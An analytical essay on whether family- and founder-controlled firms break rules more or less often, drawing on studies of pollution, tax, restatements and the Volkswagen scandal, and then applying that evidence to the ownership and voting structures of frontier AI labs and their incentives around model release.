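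Berrone and colleagues also found that family firms had better environmental performance whether or not a relative was CEO, and whether or not the CEO also chaired the board, so the restraint seems to come from the owners rather than the manager. At non-family firms, environmental performance was worse when the CEO owned more stock. A hired CEO with a large stake gains from cutting the cost of pollution control, but may have little local reputation to lose. Bank CEOs with the most at stake also did no better in the financial crisis.

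Founder-CEOs also have a better environmental record than other CEOs, at least while their companies are young. *Founder CEOs and corporate environmental violations* (Abebe and Acharya, 2022) covers major violations at S&P 1500 companies from 2009 to 2018. Companies with founder-CEOs were less likely to commit violations and committed fewer of them. As companies aged, the relationship reversed, and founder-CEOs were associated with more violations. Abebe and Acharya had predicted that a founder's influence would weaken as the company grew older and larger.

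The reversal resembles the pattern in share prices, which tended to fall when younger founders died and rise when older ones did. But few founders still run old companies, so the reversal may depend on a small number of unusual cases. Industry could also explain part of the early advantage, because energy companies, utilities and chemical firms attract the most environmental enforcement, and young founder-led companies are more likely to be in software than in oil refining. The comparison is reliable only if it adjusts well for such differences.

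### Carbon emissions and what the owner wants

A controlling shareholder can ignore pressure to pollute as well as pressure to be clean. The economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales argue that a widely held firm that chooses to be clean at shareholders' expense invites a takeover by someone who will reverse the choice. A controlling shareholder does not face this threat and can follow personal preferences.

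Dyck, Lins and colleagues (2024), in *Controlled Firms, Preferences, and Carbon Emissions*, tested this argument on 3,769 companies in 35 countries outside the US. Of these companies, 54% had a controller. For the May 2026 version, they used a large language model to search public sources for signs that a controlling family cared about the environment: donations, public advocacy, participation in environmental organisations, personal green investments and support for environmental policies.

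Companies controlled by families that showed little concern emitted about 25% more carbon than comparable widely held firms, while those whose families showed strong concern emitted about the same amount. Dyck and colleagues suggest two reasons why the concerned families didn't achieve lower emissions than widely held firms. Cutting emissions may cost more than the family is willing to pay, and controllers who take cash out of the company leave less for cleaner equipment.

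Estimates across countries and industries support the cost explanation. Where cuts were probably expensive, because the country or industry had already made the cheap ones, family firms emitted roughly 20–50% more than widely held firms, whatever the family's views. Where cheap cuts probably remained, companies whose families showed strong concern emitted 10–24% less. So a controller's values seem to reduce emissions mainly when cuts are cheap.

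A family that gives privately or avoids publicity would look indifferent in this study, because it leaves few traces for a language model to find. The study also compares different companies over only two years, 2023 and 2024. A family that makes its money from cement may support fewer green causes because of its business, which would then explain both the views and the emissions unless the adjustment for industry captured the difference.

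The main result also changed between drafts. The May 2024 draft of *Family-Controlled Firms and Environmental Sustainability* (Dyck, Lins and colleagues; 3,832 companies) reported that family firms' carbon performance was no worse than that of widely held firms and was better in some settings. But family firms scored much worse on environmental ratings based on qualitative information. The 2026 version adds the measure of families' preferences and emphasizes the companies that do worse.

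Studies also disagree because many companies used not to report their emissions. Only 18% of companies in the sample countries that met the size threshold did so in 2010, compared with 86% in 2024. Earlier research on 2010–2019 found lower emissions at family firms, but about two-thirds of its figures were estimates. If a company emits 200,000 tonnes and reports nothing, a database may assign it the 100,000 tonnes typical of its size and industry. If family firms are more likely to leave high emissions unreported, they will look cleaner than they are.

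### Why a family might pay more tax than it has to

Tax aggressiveness is how hard a company works to reduce its tax bill, legally or not. Researchers often use two kinds of measure, described by Austaxpolicy: the effective tax rate, and the gap between the profit a company reports to shareholders and the profit on which it pays tax. For example, if a company reports a profit of $100 million and pays 21% tax on only $60 million of it, its tax bill is $12.6 million, its effective rate is 12.6%, and the gap is $40 million. A more aggressive company would have a lower rate and a wider gap.

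*Are Family Firms more Tax Aggressive than Non-family Firms?* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2010) found that firms owned or run by founding families were less aggressive in avoiding tax than other firms on several measures. A small set of tax shelter cases led to a similar conclusion. These cases are useful evidence because a low effective tax rate may have innocent causes, such as a tax credit for research.

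Chen and colleagues think the result arises because a controlling family has more to lose from avoiding tax than a hired manager does, even though it also has more to gain. A family that owns half of a company keeps half of any tax it saves, while a manager with 0.5% of the shares keeps very little. But complicated tax arrangements can hide payments to insiders, so other shareholders may suspect the family of taking money and pay less for the shares. If a scheme saves $10 million in tax but causes investors to value a $2 billion company 1% lower, the family gains $5 million from the saving and loses $10 million on its half of the shares.

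That cost matters only to a family that plans to sell shares, issue new ones or borrow against them. A family that intends to hold its stake for another generation could ignore the share price. Chen and colleagues also suggest that families fear the penalty and embarrassment of a tax audit more than other owners do, which is a more persuasive explanation for such a family.

If the fear of embarrassment is the main reason, a wedge between votes and cash-flow rights should make a controller more careful about tax. The founder with 10% of the shares and 52.6% of the votes would receive only $1 million of a $10 million tax saving, but would bear all the damage to their reputation. None of these results tests that directly.

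### Founders and misstated accounts

The strongest evidence against family CEOs comes from restatements, which are corrections of profits a company has already published. Agrawal and Chadha (2005), in *Corporate Governance and Accounting Scandals*, compared 159 US companies that restated their earnings with 159 others of similar size in the same industries. Companies were more likely to restate if the CEO belonged to the founding family, and Agrawal and Chadha describe the difference as large and statistically significant.

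*Corporate Governance and Accounting Scandals* (Agrawal and Chadha, 2003), an earlier draft that used the same number of companies, gives reason for caution about the published result. The CEO belonged to the founding family in 26% of the restating companies and 20% of the others, or about 42 companies against 31, and the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.10). Family status was also insignificant when the researchers added it to their main estimates. The published result therefore depends on how they adjusted for other factors.

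Another finding appears in both versions and is easier to trust. Companies were much less likely to restate their earnings if at least one independent director had a background in accounting or finance. In the draft, 18% of restating companies had such a director, compared with 44% of the others. If only one company in a matched pair had one, the estimates imply about a 20% chance that it was the one that restated.

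Boards' formal independence made no difference. The median board had 71% independent directors in both groups, and the CEO chaired the board about equally often. A director who can read the accounts may catch a problem that independent directors without that training would miss. A controller who chooses the board can leave such a director off it, which is one way control could lead to bad accounts without any intention to deceive.

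Donoher (2009), in *Firm founders, boards, and misleading disclosures*, also found more restatements at companies with founders. Longer-serving directors seemed to reduce misleading disclosures, but this did not explain the founders' effect. Donoher suggests that founders may win over the directors who are supposed to supervise them.

Restatements are not the same as fraud, however. *Patrolling the Securities Laws*, a study of investigations by the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), finds that companies with founder-CEOs had smaller discretionary accruals. These are the part of reported profit that comes from accounting judgments rather than cash and that a company's ordinary business doesn't explain. Researchers treat large discretionary accruals as a sign that managers are manipulating profits. Shareholders were also less likely to sue founder-led companies.

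These results can be compatible. Agrawal and Chadha matched companies on size and industry but not on age, and founder-led companies tend to be young. A young, fast-growing company may have too few accountants to keep up, so it makes and corrects more mistakes even if its founder isn't trying to deceive anyone. This would explain why founder-led companies restate their accounts more often but show smaller signs of manipulation. The samples also differ. *Patrolling the Securities Laws* reports less volatile share returns at founder-led companies, while Fahlenbrach, and Adams and colleagues, found more volatile returns, so its founders may not resemble theirs.

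### Employees

Families that protect their name outside the company don't necessarily treat their own workers better. In *Are Family Firms Really More Socially Responsible?* (2014), Cruz, Larraza-Kintana and colleagues argue that families' concern for socioemotional wealth improves a company's conduct towards outsiders but worsens its social conduct internally. According to a summary from the business school IESE, *Social responsibility in family firms* (2015), family firms are less likely to adopt social practices that benefit internal stakeholders.

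These results concern company policies, not injuries or breaches of safety law. A family firm could have few formal programmes for staff and still run a safe factory. The family firms with lower toxic emissions did not necessarily have fewer accidents, because the neighbours whose opinion the family values may never hear a worker's complaint.

### Reputation, patience and weak boards

Whether controlled firms break more or fewer rules seems to depend on who would notice the offence and who could stop it. Pollution and tax offences can hurt the family's name, because outsiders can see smoke or a dirty river and a tax scandal makes the news. Misstated profits are harder to see from outside, and a powerful founder can influence the directors and auditors who are best placed to stop them.

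Long horizons also matter when an offence saves money now but leads to a larger bill later. Suppose a company can save $1 million a year for ten years by disposing of waste carelessly, but must then pay $15 million to clean it up. With interest at 5%, the savings are worth $7.7 million today and the clean-up costs $9.2 million, so an owner who will still be there should refuse. A manager who expects to leave after five years sees only the savings. The owner's longer horizon helps only if the company eventually pays, so the benefit disappears if a parent company can leave the bill with a bankrupt subsidiary.

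Accounts are different because misstating them can help a founder in the short run. A founder who needs money and doesn't want to sell many votes has a strong reason to keep the share price high. If the company's real results later reach the inflated figures, nobody may ever find out.

This explanation fits the results, but it was devised after they were known. The studies use different companies, periods and definitions of a family firm, and none compares pollution, tax and accounting at the same companies. A stricter test would follow one set of companies and check whether those with the most visible family names pollute less, and whether this holds at plants far from home.

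### Detected offences and actual ones

The number of recorded offenders depends on how many companies break the rules and how many of those regulators catch. Suppose 10 out of every 100 founder-led companies break a rule each year, compared with 8 out of every 100 others. If regulators catch 30% of the founder-led offenders and 50% of the others, records will include three offenders per 100 founder-led companies and four per 100 others, so founder-led companies will look more law-abiding even though they break rules more often.

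| Evidence | What it counts | Who brings it to light | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic emissions (Berrone and colleagues) | Releases, mostly legal | The company | Releases that it leaves out of its reports |
| Environmental violations (Abebe and Acharya) | Major incidents | Usually a regulator | Breaches that nobody finds |
| Tax aggressiveness (Chen and colleagues) | Low tax relative to profit | The company's accounts | Whether the scheme was legal |
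| Restatements (Agrawal and Chadha) | Corrected profits | Usually the company | False figures that nobody corrects |
| Investigations (*Patrolling the Securities Laws*) | Cases the SEC opened | The SEC | Whether the company did anything wrong |

Restatements are especially hard to interpret, because more of them could mean worse accounts or more honest corrections. Of the 159 restatements in Agrawal and Chadha's sample, the company itself started at least 72, regulators prompted 25 and auditors prompted 15. Agrawal and Chadha acknowledge that a restatement might be good news, because it shows that the company has decided to clean up its accounts. A founder whom nobody can dismiss might find it easier either to admit a mistake or to hide it.

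Enforcement records also depend on where regulators choose to look. *Patrolling the Securities Laws* finds that founder-CEO firms were 18% more likely than the average firm to face a confidential SEC investigation, even though they showed weaker signs of manipulation. The study suggests that the SEC responds mainly to founders' personal traits, such as their power. If founder-led companies offended as often as others, and investigators uncovered offences in proportion to how often they looked, the record would still show about 18% more offences at founder-led companies. A study that relied only on enforcement cases would then overstate founders' misconduct.

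Environmental regulators miss offences too. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has limited staff and tends to inspect plants it already suspects, and experts think far more companies break the rules than it can detect. The family firms' lower emissions are also self-reported. Researchers can partly check such reports against independent readings, and the same would be true if AI rules relied on labs to report their own failures.

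### The penalties that a controller escapes

CEOs of most large companies can lose their jobs over an environmental offence. *Toxic CEOs, ESG Funds as Watchdogs, and the Labor Market Outcomes* (Lel, 2023) covers US companies from 2002 to 2020, about 5.1% of which faced EPA enforcement in a typical year. After an enforcement action, a CEO's chance of dismissal rose by 1.8 percentage points, against an average of 8.7%. CEOs also held about 3% fewer seats on other companies' boards, and about 8% fewer within three years. Terry College of Business' *Toxic CEOs* gives similar figures for the published version, including a rise in dismissals equal to 21.8% of the average rate.

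These penalties are recent. Enforcement raised the chance of dismissal by 0.1 percentage points between 2002 and 2009, which is indistinguishable from zero, and by 2.6 points between 2010 and 2020. Lel links the change to the BP oil spill of 2010, greater media attention and the growth of funds that invest according to environmental and social criteria. In the year after enforcement, CEOs of companies in the top quarter for ownership by such funds lost about 8% of their outside board seats, relative to CEOs in the bottom quarter. Shareholders of other companies also cast about 1.5 percentage points more votes against these CEOs in director elections.

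The fines were small, averaging $5,323 a year per company, or roughly $100,000 for each year in which a company faced enforcement. Whether there was a case mattered more to a CEO's career than how large it was. The published article, *Toxic Chief Executive Officers; Environmental, Social, and Governance Institutional Investors as Watchdogs*, adds that shareholders were most concerned about violations that could create legal liabilities later. That concern protects outsiders only when they can eventually make the company pay.

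Lel compares each company with itself over time and controls for profits, which rules out many other explanations. But a CEO who neglects pollution control may also manage badly in ways that profits don't show yet, and the board may be acting on that too. The study also pools all kinds of ownership, so it doesn't directly show what happens to founders or controllers.

A founder with 52.6% of the votes can't lose their job without agreeing to it. Other companies can still refuse to put the founder on their boards, but that matters little to someone whose wealth and status come from their own company. Founders without a majority have some protection too. Among 96 newly public companies that disclosed accounting irregularities, 29% of founder-CEOs lost their jobs, compared with 49% of other CEOs.

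The protection removes only a small threat, and poor profits put a CEO's job at much greater risk than pollution does. On average, enforcement leads to 18 extra dismissals for every 1,000 companies that face it, so most CEOs keep their jobs whoever owns the company. Because 5.1% of companies face enforcement each year, it adds about 0.09 percentage points to the annual dismissal rate across all companies, or about one in every hundred CEO departures.

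This helps explain why the fear of dismissal can make a company pollute more. Kang, Kim and Kim (2024), in *Managerial Career Concerns and Corporate Environmental Policies*, studied a legal doctrine that lets a company stop a former employee from joining a rival where they would inevitably use its trade secrets. US state courts adopted it at different times, and each adoption left CEOs in that state with fewer other jobs open to them if they lost their own. Toxic emissions from their companies' plants then rose, especially where the CEO was at high risk of dismissal, and profits also improved.

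These CEOs probably cut spending on pollution control to improve results quickly. A founder who can't be dismissed doesn't need to. Control therefore removes both a weak penalty for pollution that regulators catch and a constant pressure to raise profits at outsiders' expense. The lower emissions of family firms suggest that the pressure matters more on average, though owners who care little about the environment can still choose to pollute.

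### Volkswagen

These protections failed badly at Volkswagen. In September 2015, the EPA accused the company of installing software in its diesel cars that detected emissions tests and cut exhaust fumes only during them. Volkswagen admitted that about 11 million cars worldwide had the software. The Porsche and Piëch families, descendants of the engineer who designed the first Volkswagen, held just over half of the votes and a little under a third of the capital.

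By the reasoning about reputation and patience, these owners should have been unusually careful, because they were long-term holders with a famous name to protect. But the company did not carry that name, and its CEO, Martin Winterkorn, was a hired manager. He resigned within a week of the accusation, so having a controlling owner did not protect him. The families kept their votes, and no other shareholder had enough votes to replace them.

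The case also shows that offences can go undetected for years. Volkswagen had sold the cars in the US since the 2009 model year, so a study of violations with data ending in 2014 would have counted a family firm as compliant for six years while it was cheating.

The Volkswagen scandal shows that family control does not rule out large-scale deliberate fraud, but one case can't show whether such fraud is more or less common at family firms. Families controlled 42% of the companies in Dyck and colleagues' sample. If family firms committed such frauds as often as other firms, 42% of the frauds would happen at family firms. If they committed them half as often, about 27% would. Even if the case had been picked at random, finding it at a family firm would favour equal rates over the lower rate by odds of only about 1.6 to 1. The case was not picked at random, since people remember Volkswagen for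 the size of the scandal and cite it here because a family controls the company. BP, whose oil spill did much to change how investors treat CEOs, had no controlling shareholder.

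## Who controls the frontier labs at the end of 2026

The families that controlled Volkswagen did not run it. Frontier labs divide power in more ways. Elon Musk has more than four-fifths of the votes at SpaceX, which owns the lab xAI, while Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, held no stock in it when it reorganised in October 2025.

A researcher adding these companies to a dataset would record the founders' voting and cash-flow rights, who elects the directors, and who can dismiss the chief executive.

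| Company | Founders' votes | Founders' cash-flow rights | Wedge | Who elects the board | Who can dismiss the CEO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpaceX (xAI) | Musk, 82.3% | 46%, or 40% without unearned stock | 36 or 42 points | Musk | Musk |
| Meta | Mark Zuckerberg, about 61% | About 14% | About 47 points | Zuckerberg | The board, which Zuckerberg can replace |
| Alphabet (Google DeepMind) | Larry Page and Sergey Brin, just over 50% together | About 12% | About 40 points | Page and Brin, if they agree | The board, which the two can replace |
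| Anthropic | Seven co-founders, about 61% together | About 10% | About 51 points | A trust elects the majority, and the founders can decide the rest | The board |
| OpenAI | Altman, none | None | None | The OpenAI Foundation | The board |

*Figures for SpaceX and Anthropic describe each company just after its 2026 listing. Those for Meta and Alphabet are approximate and date from 2025. OpenAI's arrangements date from its October 2025 reorganisation.*

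A single founder controls SpaceX, and another controls Meta. Alphabet most resembles these two companies because its founders can elect the whole board, but it takes two of them to do so and neither is chief executive. Anthropic's founders share power with a trust, and no founder has a majority at OpenAI.

### One founder in control

SpaceX acquired xAI in February 2026 and went public in June. Press figures for Musk's share of the votes vary because they describe different dates. In April, The Next Web's *SpaceX’s public IPO filing confirms Musk and insiders retain dominant voting control* (2026) reported that Musk held about 79% of the votes and 42% of the equity. A month later, investingLive (2026) and Axios' *Elon Musk's SpaceX IPO filing is out* (2026) reported 85.1% of the votes, his share before the company sold new stock.

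SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the early June prospectus, gives 82.4% after the sale, or 82.3% if the underwriters bought all the extra shares offered to them. SpaceX (2026) later announced that they had, so 82.3% is the right figure.

Musk's cash-flow rights are harder to determine. The share counts in the prospectus imply that he holds about 46% of the stock. This includes 1.3 billion shares that he can already vote but has not yet earned. He earns a billion of them in stages as SpaceX's market value rises from $500 billion to $7.5 trillion, but only if the company also establishes a permanent colony of at least a million people on Mars. The other 302 million depend on similar market-value targets and on data centres away from Earth that can deliver 100 terawatts of computing a year.

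Musk may never own the unearned shares outright. Leaving them out of his stake lowers it to about 40% and widens the wedge from 36 to 42 points. These shares carry about a fifth of all the votes, but he would still have about 78% of the votes without them, so he controls the company either way.

A clause in SpaceX's S-1 also protects Musk's job more directly than extra votes do. *Reading SpaceX's S-1* (2026), a commentary on the filing, quotes the clause, which bars his removal as director, chairman or chief executive without the approval of a majority of the Class B votes, and he holds most of the Class B stock. In a letter described by Fortune (2026), the overseers of several investment funds pointed out that he can lose these jobs only by voting against himself.

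Meta's directors, unlike SpaceX's, could dismiss their chief executive. Zuckerberg could then use his 61% of the votes to replace them and would probably be reinstated, but the directors could act first in an emergency.

The Class B shareholders also elect a majority of SpaceX's board by themselves, so Musk could keep control of the board with much less than the 9.1% of all shares that a founder with ordinary ten-vote stock needs. He has about 5.2 billion of the 5.7 billion Class B shares. Most sales turn a Class B share into a Class A share with one vote, so the Class B group would shrink as he sold. He could sell until he had just over half a billion Class B shares, about 4% of the company, and still outvote the other Class B holders. By then he would have lost his majority of the total votes and the certainty of choosing the remaining directors, but he could still elect most of the board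 and block his own removal.

This calculation assumes that the other Class B holders keep their shares. It ignores options on further Class B stock and any reason Musk has to stay invested, including the unearned shares. But these rules would let a controller sell down well below the 25% in the critics' usual example and keep control.

Investors who can't outvote a controller can normally sue. SpaceX's bylaws limit where and how they can sue, and require arbitration, where a private arbitrator decides instead of a court. SpaceX warns in its prospectus that this could stop investors from pursuing some claims or make claims more expensive. Fortune reports that the requirement covers all shareholder claims and that the SEC only recently began to allow such clauses. Buyers of SpaceX stock could read these terms and pay less because of them. The terms bind shareholders, so they would not by themselves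 apply to a member of the public injured by one of the company's products.

SpaceX also qualifies as a controlled company under Nasdaq rules, so it is exempt from some requirements for independent directors. It plans to use the exemption for the committee that sets executives' pay and nominates directors. Two of that committee's three expected members count as independent.

Alphabet uses ten-vote shares too, along with a third class of stock that has no votes and lets the company pay staff in shares without diluting anyone's control. Its founders, Page and Brin, each have about a quarter of the votes, so the other shareholders would decide the outcome if they disagreed. Both sit on the board, while a hired CEO, Sundar Pichai, runs the company. Alphabet is therefore the one company of the five that clearly fits Sonnenfeld and Tian's defence of controllers, in which an owner with enough votes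 supervises a hired manager.

### Founders beside a trust

Anthropic listed on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. It sold 980 million shares at $83 each and reached a valuation of about $2 trillion that day, according to The Korea Times' *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut*. Its seven co-founders are Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei, Tom Brown, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Christopher Olah. Dario Amodei is chief executive, and his sister Daniela is president and chairs the board.

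Anthropic has five classes of stock (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*). The public can buy only Class A, which has one vote per share. Class N belongs mainly to business partners such as Amazon and Google, and has the same claim on profits as Class A but normally no votes. The other three classes have no economic rights. Class E gives employees votes on a few matters, and Classes F and T consist of a single share each.

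#### The Class F share

The Class F share carries 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters. It belongs to Founder LLC, whose members are the seven co-founders. Because the percentage is fixed, the share's number of votes changes with the amount of Class A stock. If Class A shareholders have 7.5 billion votes, the Class F share has about 7.53 billion.

Founder LLC will keep 50.1% of the votes however much stock Anthropic issues. With ordinary high-vote stock, new shares can dilute the founder's votes. If the company in the earlier example sold 20 million more shares to the public, its founder would fall from 52.6% of the votes to 47.6% and lose the majority.

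Each founder has one vote in the LLC, regardless of how much stock they own. A majority usually decides, though Libnanews' *Anthropic* says some decisions need a higher threshold. According to Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live*, any four of the seven can therefore direct the share, and Dario Amodei cannot do so alone. Protos adds that Benjamin Mann, often called a co-founder, is not a member.

If the founders can't reach a majority, the LLC generally has to split the Class F votes in the same proportions as Class A shareholders' votes. With seven members, the LLC could deadlock on a yes-or-no question only if someone abstained or had left. The founders would then lose their decisive influence, because the public holds most of the Class A stock.

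The arrangement starts to lapse if fewer than three of the seven founders remain for 90 days in a row. Anthropic takes back the share for nothing 450 days later, about a year and a half after the process begins. While exactly three founders remain, two of them form a majority. After the share is gone, Class A shareholders will decide general matters, and the board will divide into three groups with staggered three-year terms, according to a Reuters report on the filing carried by KSL. Staggered terms slow a hostile takeover because a bidder can't replace every director at one annual meeting.

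#### What the founders own

Press reports put the joint stake of Anthropic's seven founders at either about 10% or about 22%, depending on which shares they count. The 22% covers only Class A stock, according to Astera's *Сооснователи Anthropic планируют продать часть акций при выходе на биржу*, a Russian summary of the filing. This matches Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, which gives each founder about 3.2% of Class A after the listing. The 10% in the Korea Times is a Reuters calculation for the whole company, including Class N.

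A separate check gives the same answer. Lichtenberg reports that Anthropic put 846.8 million Class N shares, about 5% of the company, into its own charitable fund, which implies a total of roughly 17 billion shares. The founders hold about 1.67 billion, or 10%, which is the right figure for measuring their cash-flow rights.

Class A shareholders together have 49.9% of the votes, so a 3.2% holding of Class A carries 1.6% of the total. The seven founders' combined 22% of Class A adds about 11 points to the Class F share's 50.1%, for a total of about 61% if they all vote the same way. Astera's figure of 51.1% doesn't match this and may be a mistake.

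The wedge is already about 51 points and will probably change little as the founders' stake shrinks. Each founder has pledged to give away 80% of their Anthropic stock, which would leave them together with about 2% of the company and about 52% of the votes if the recipients voted independently. The recipients may not always do so, because Dario Amodei already has the right to vote 4.6 million shares that belong to donor-advised funds. Lichtenberg notes that a founder can keep a say over the Class F share even after giving away 98% of their stock. If all seven did so, they would together be entitled to about 0.2% of the profits.

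#### The trust

The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which Anthropic created in 2023, holds the Class T share, which lets it elect and remove a majority of the board. The founders' voting majority decides only the remaining seats. Four of the trust's five seats are filled. Neil Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative, is the chair, and the other trustees are Richard Fontaine, Ben Bernanke and Christopher Stubbs.

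The trust does not manage the company or vote on ordinary shareholder matters. To remove Dario Amodei as chief executive, the trustees would need a majority of the board to agree, and they could replace the directors they had elected until it did. The founders could not stop this by voting in an ordinary director election.

Large decisions such as mergers normally need the approval of both the board and the shareholders, so either the trust's directors or the founders can block them. Anthropic warned investors that the arrangement could make an unwanted merger or takeover bid harder, according to UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights*, which relays a CNBC report.

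In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz concludes from the filing that the founders can overrule the trust if the employees side with them. If he is right, the staff's Class E shares could decide a serious dispute between the founders and the trustees. He also expects the trust to run Anthropic once enough founders have left, because the trust's share does not expire.

Anthropic is a controlled company under Nasdaq rules because of the trust's power over the board, not the founders' votes. It has used the resulting exemption to put Daniela Amodei, one of the founders, on the committee that nominates directors, even though the founders can't elect most of the board. Financial Express reports that a majority of the directors are independent, as are all members of the audit and pay committees.

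### No founder majority

OpenAI's ownership is harder to check than that of the other four because its shares are not listed. Since the reorganisation of October 2025, a non-profit, the OpenAI Foundation, has had the right to appoint and remove all the directors of the company that runs the business. The foundation then held about 26% of the stock and Microsoft about 27%, but Microsoft had no comparable power over the board.

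Later fundraising has probably reduced both stakes. OpenAI raised $122 billion in March 2026 at a valuation of $730 billion. If that valuation excluded the new money, the new investors received about 14% of the company, and the foundation's 26% would have fallen to about 22% unless it acquired more shares. The foundation's right to appoint the directors does not depend on the size of its stake.

Altman is a co-founder and the chief executive, and he sits on the boards of both the company and the foundation. He received no shares in the reorganisation, so he has no cash-flow rights and lacks the votes that let Musk and Zuckerberg choose their boards. The foundation's directors do not answer to shareholders and, as in many non-profits, choose their own successors.

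Formally, Altman is easier to dismiss than the founders who control SpaceX and Meta. The directors of OpenAI's non-profit, which controlled the business then as it does now, dismissed him in November 2023. Nearly all the employees threatened to leave, and he returned within five days, while most of the directors who had removed him left. Inventors also left other companies after a founder's exit, but at OpenAI the threat to leave was enough to reverse the decision. A dataset built from share registers would not capture this protection.

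OpenAI announced on 8 June 2026 that it had confidentially submitted a prospectus for an IPO, and added that some of its plans would probably be easier to carry out as a private company. In September, Altman told Garfinkle (*Sam Altman says OpenAI’s IPO window has been pushed to 2027*, 2026) that it would be an "ill-advised moment" to list. He ruled out 2026 because of the work the company had to do on safety and alignment, according to *Sam Altman calls 2026 an ‘ill-advised moment’ for OpenAI IPO, eyes 2027* (Financial Express, 2026).

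Safety is unlikely to be the whole explanation. In June, OpenAI was already leaning towards listing in 2027, mainly because Altman insisted on a $1 trillion valuation, according to three people involved in the discussions. The Decoder's *Altman won't go public for less than $1 trillion* (2026) summarises their account from a *New York Times* report. Advisers were also worried about volatile technology shares and about SpaceX, whose stock had fallen from a high of $202 to $153 within weeks of its listing. In August, OpenAI's chief financial officer told employees that the company would be public in 2027, though possibly sooner if the business kept accelerating.

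A stock market listing would probably reveal more about who owns OpenAI, but would not by itself change who controls it. Control depends on whether the foundation keeps its right to appoint the directors, whether Altman receives stock, and how many votes that stock carries.

### Structures missing from earlier samples

Founders with ten-vote stock, like those at Meta and Alphabet, appear throughout the studies of dual-class companies, but Zuckerberg, Page and Brin have much smaller stakes than usual. The ratio of insiders' votes to their cash-flow rights was about 1.5 in the first full list of US dual-class firms, compared with about 4.4 for Zuckerberg and 4.3 for Page and Brin. Musk's ratio is 1.8, or 2.1 without his unearned shares, which is closer to the historical average.

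The ratio leaves out the most unusual features of SpaceX, which are the clause that protects Musk's job and the requirement that shareholders arbitrate. Few if any companies in those samples can have required arbitration, because the SEC began to allow it only recently. The samples therefore provide little evidence about how a controller behaves when shareholders can neither outvote the controller nor go to court.

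Anthropic's filing describes its structure as having no direct precedent among public companies, but parts of it resemble structures elsewhere, such as the New York Times Company's, as Lichtenberg's headline suggests. A family trust holds most of the New York Times Company stock that elects about 70% of the directors. Unlike Anthropic's trust, though, the family also has a claim on its company's profits. If a researcher treats Anthropic's trust as the controller, the ratio of votes to cash-flow rights can't be calculated, because it would mean dividing by zero.

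Different coding rules also give very different answers for Anthropic's founders. Faccio and colleagues counted the smallest stake in a chain of companies as the owner's votes. Each founder has one-seventh (14.3%) of the votes in Founder LLC, which has 50.1% of the votes in Anthropic. By this rule each founder would have 14.3% through the LLC and another 1.6% directly, so the company would appear to have several medium-sized shareholders and no controller. If a researcher counted the seven founders as one group, as studies often do with a family, the group would have 61%. The researcher's choice of rule, made before looking at any results, determines whether Anthropic counts as having one dominant owner, seven owners who can check one another or a trust in charge.

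Foundations control several large European companies, including the Danish firms Novo Nordisk and Carlsberg, so OpenAI's arrangement is less novel than Anthropic's. But none of the studies described earlier reports separate results for foundation-controlled companies. The results for family-controlled companies would be a poor substitute, because a family may fear losing its fortune or good name, while a foundation's directors have no personal stake in the profits and no shares to leave to their children.

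The three signs of CEO power that Adams and colleagues used would also produce an odd ranking, with Altman, who has no votes, above Musk, who has 82.3% of them. Musk shows only one sign, being a founder, because Gwynne Shotwell is SpaceX's president and also a director. Altman is both a founder and, judging by the directors OpenAI announced in October 2025, the only executive on the board.

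## Where frontier labs differ from the firms that were studied

Adams and colleagues devised their signs of power for the Fortune 500 companies of the 1990s, so unsurprisingly they fit OpenAI and SpaceX badly. A finding about ordinary companies can still apply to a frontier lab if the mechanism behind it also operates there. Some mechanisms do, while others work differently or can't be measured.

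### Harm that exceeds the value of the company

Most of the studies measure risk by swings in profits or share prices, which owners bear, but the worst outcomes at a lab would fall on other people. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment stress-testing at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%. This is one researcher's judgment, but a much smaller chance would still matter.

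The example of a bank that gambles with depositors' money extends to this kind of harm. Suppose a lab is worth $1 trillion and has no debt. If it tests a new model for longer, its value will stay the same. If it releases the model now, its value will rise to $1.05 trillion, but there is a 1% chance of a disaster that does $20 trillion of damage. If the disaster happened, the victims would receive everything the lab has.

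| $ billion | Test for longer | Release, no disaster (99%) | Release, disaster (1%) | Release on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owners | 1,000 | 1,050 | 0 | 1,039.5 |
| Victims | 0 | 0 | −18,950 | −189.5 |
| Total | 1,000 | 1,050 | −18,950 | 850 |

On average, an early release makes the owners $39.5 billion better off and costs everyone together $150 billion. The owners would choose it if the chance of disaster were below about 4.8%, but the total benefits to everyone exceed the total costs only if it is below 0.25%.

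More equity removed the bank's incentive to gamble, but this lab is funded entirely by equity and its owners still want to gamble. If the gain from an early release stayed at $50 billion, they would prefer to wait only if the lab were worth more than about $5 trillion. A government insurer also acts for a bank's depositors, while the people a lab harms may live in countries whose governments have no authority over it.

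Every shareholder gains from the early release in proportion to their cash-flow rights, so a widely held lab would have the same incentive as a controlled one. But a controller can overrule the other shareholders, either to release the model or to hold it back.

Limited liability would not protect a founder from a disaster that killed everyone, which gives founders a reason to be cautious. But a founder who expects a rival to build the same system a few months later may think waiting would make them little safer.

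The incentive that Akey and Appel found at polluting subsidiaries is therefore likely to be stronger at a lab. Volatility, the usual measure of risk, would not reveal this danger before a disaster happened.

### Founders' personal fortunes

The European evidence suggests that owners with most of their wealth in one company run it more cautiously. Anthropic's founders appear to be in that position. Financial Express reports that each holds between 241 and 245 million Class A shares, including some options. Each stake is worth about $20 billion at the offer price. Existing shareholders sold only about 24 million shares in the offering, according to figures in the Hindustan Times. The founders agreed not to sell most of their stock for up to a year, The Tech Portal reports.

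The effect may be weaker at this scale. Someone with logarithmic utility dislikes losing 99% of their wealth equally whether they start with $1 million or $20 billion. But a founder whose $20 billion falls to $200 million can live much as before, while a mill owner whose $1 million falls to $10,000 can't, so logarithmic utility probably exaggerates how cautious billionaires are.

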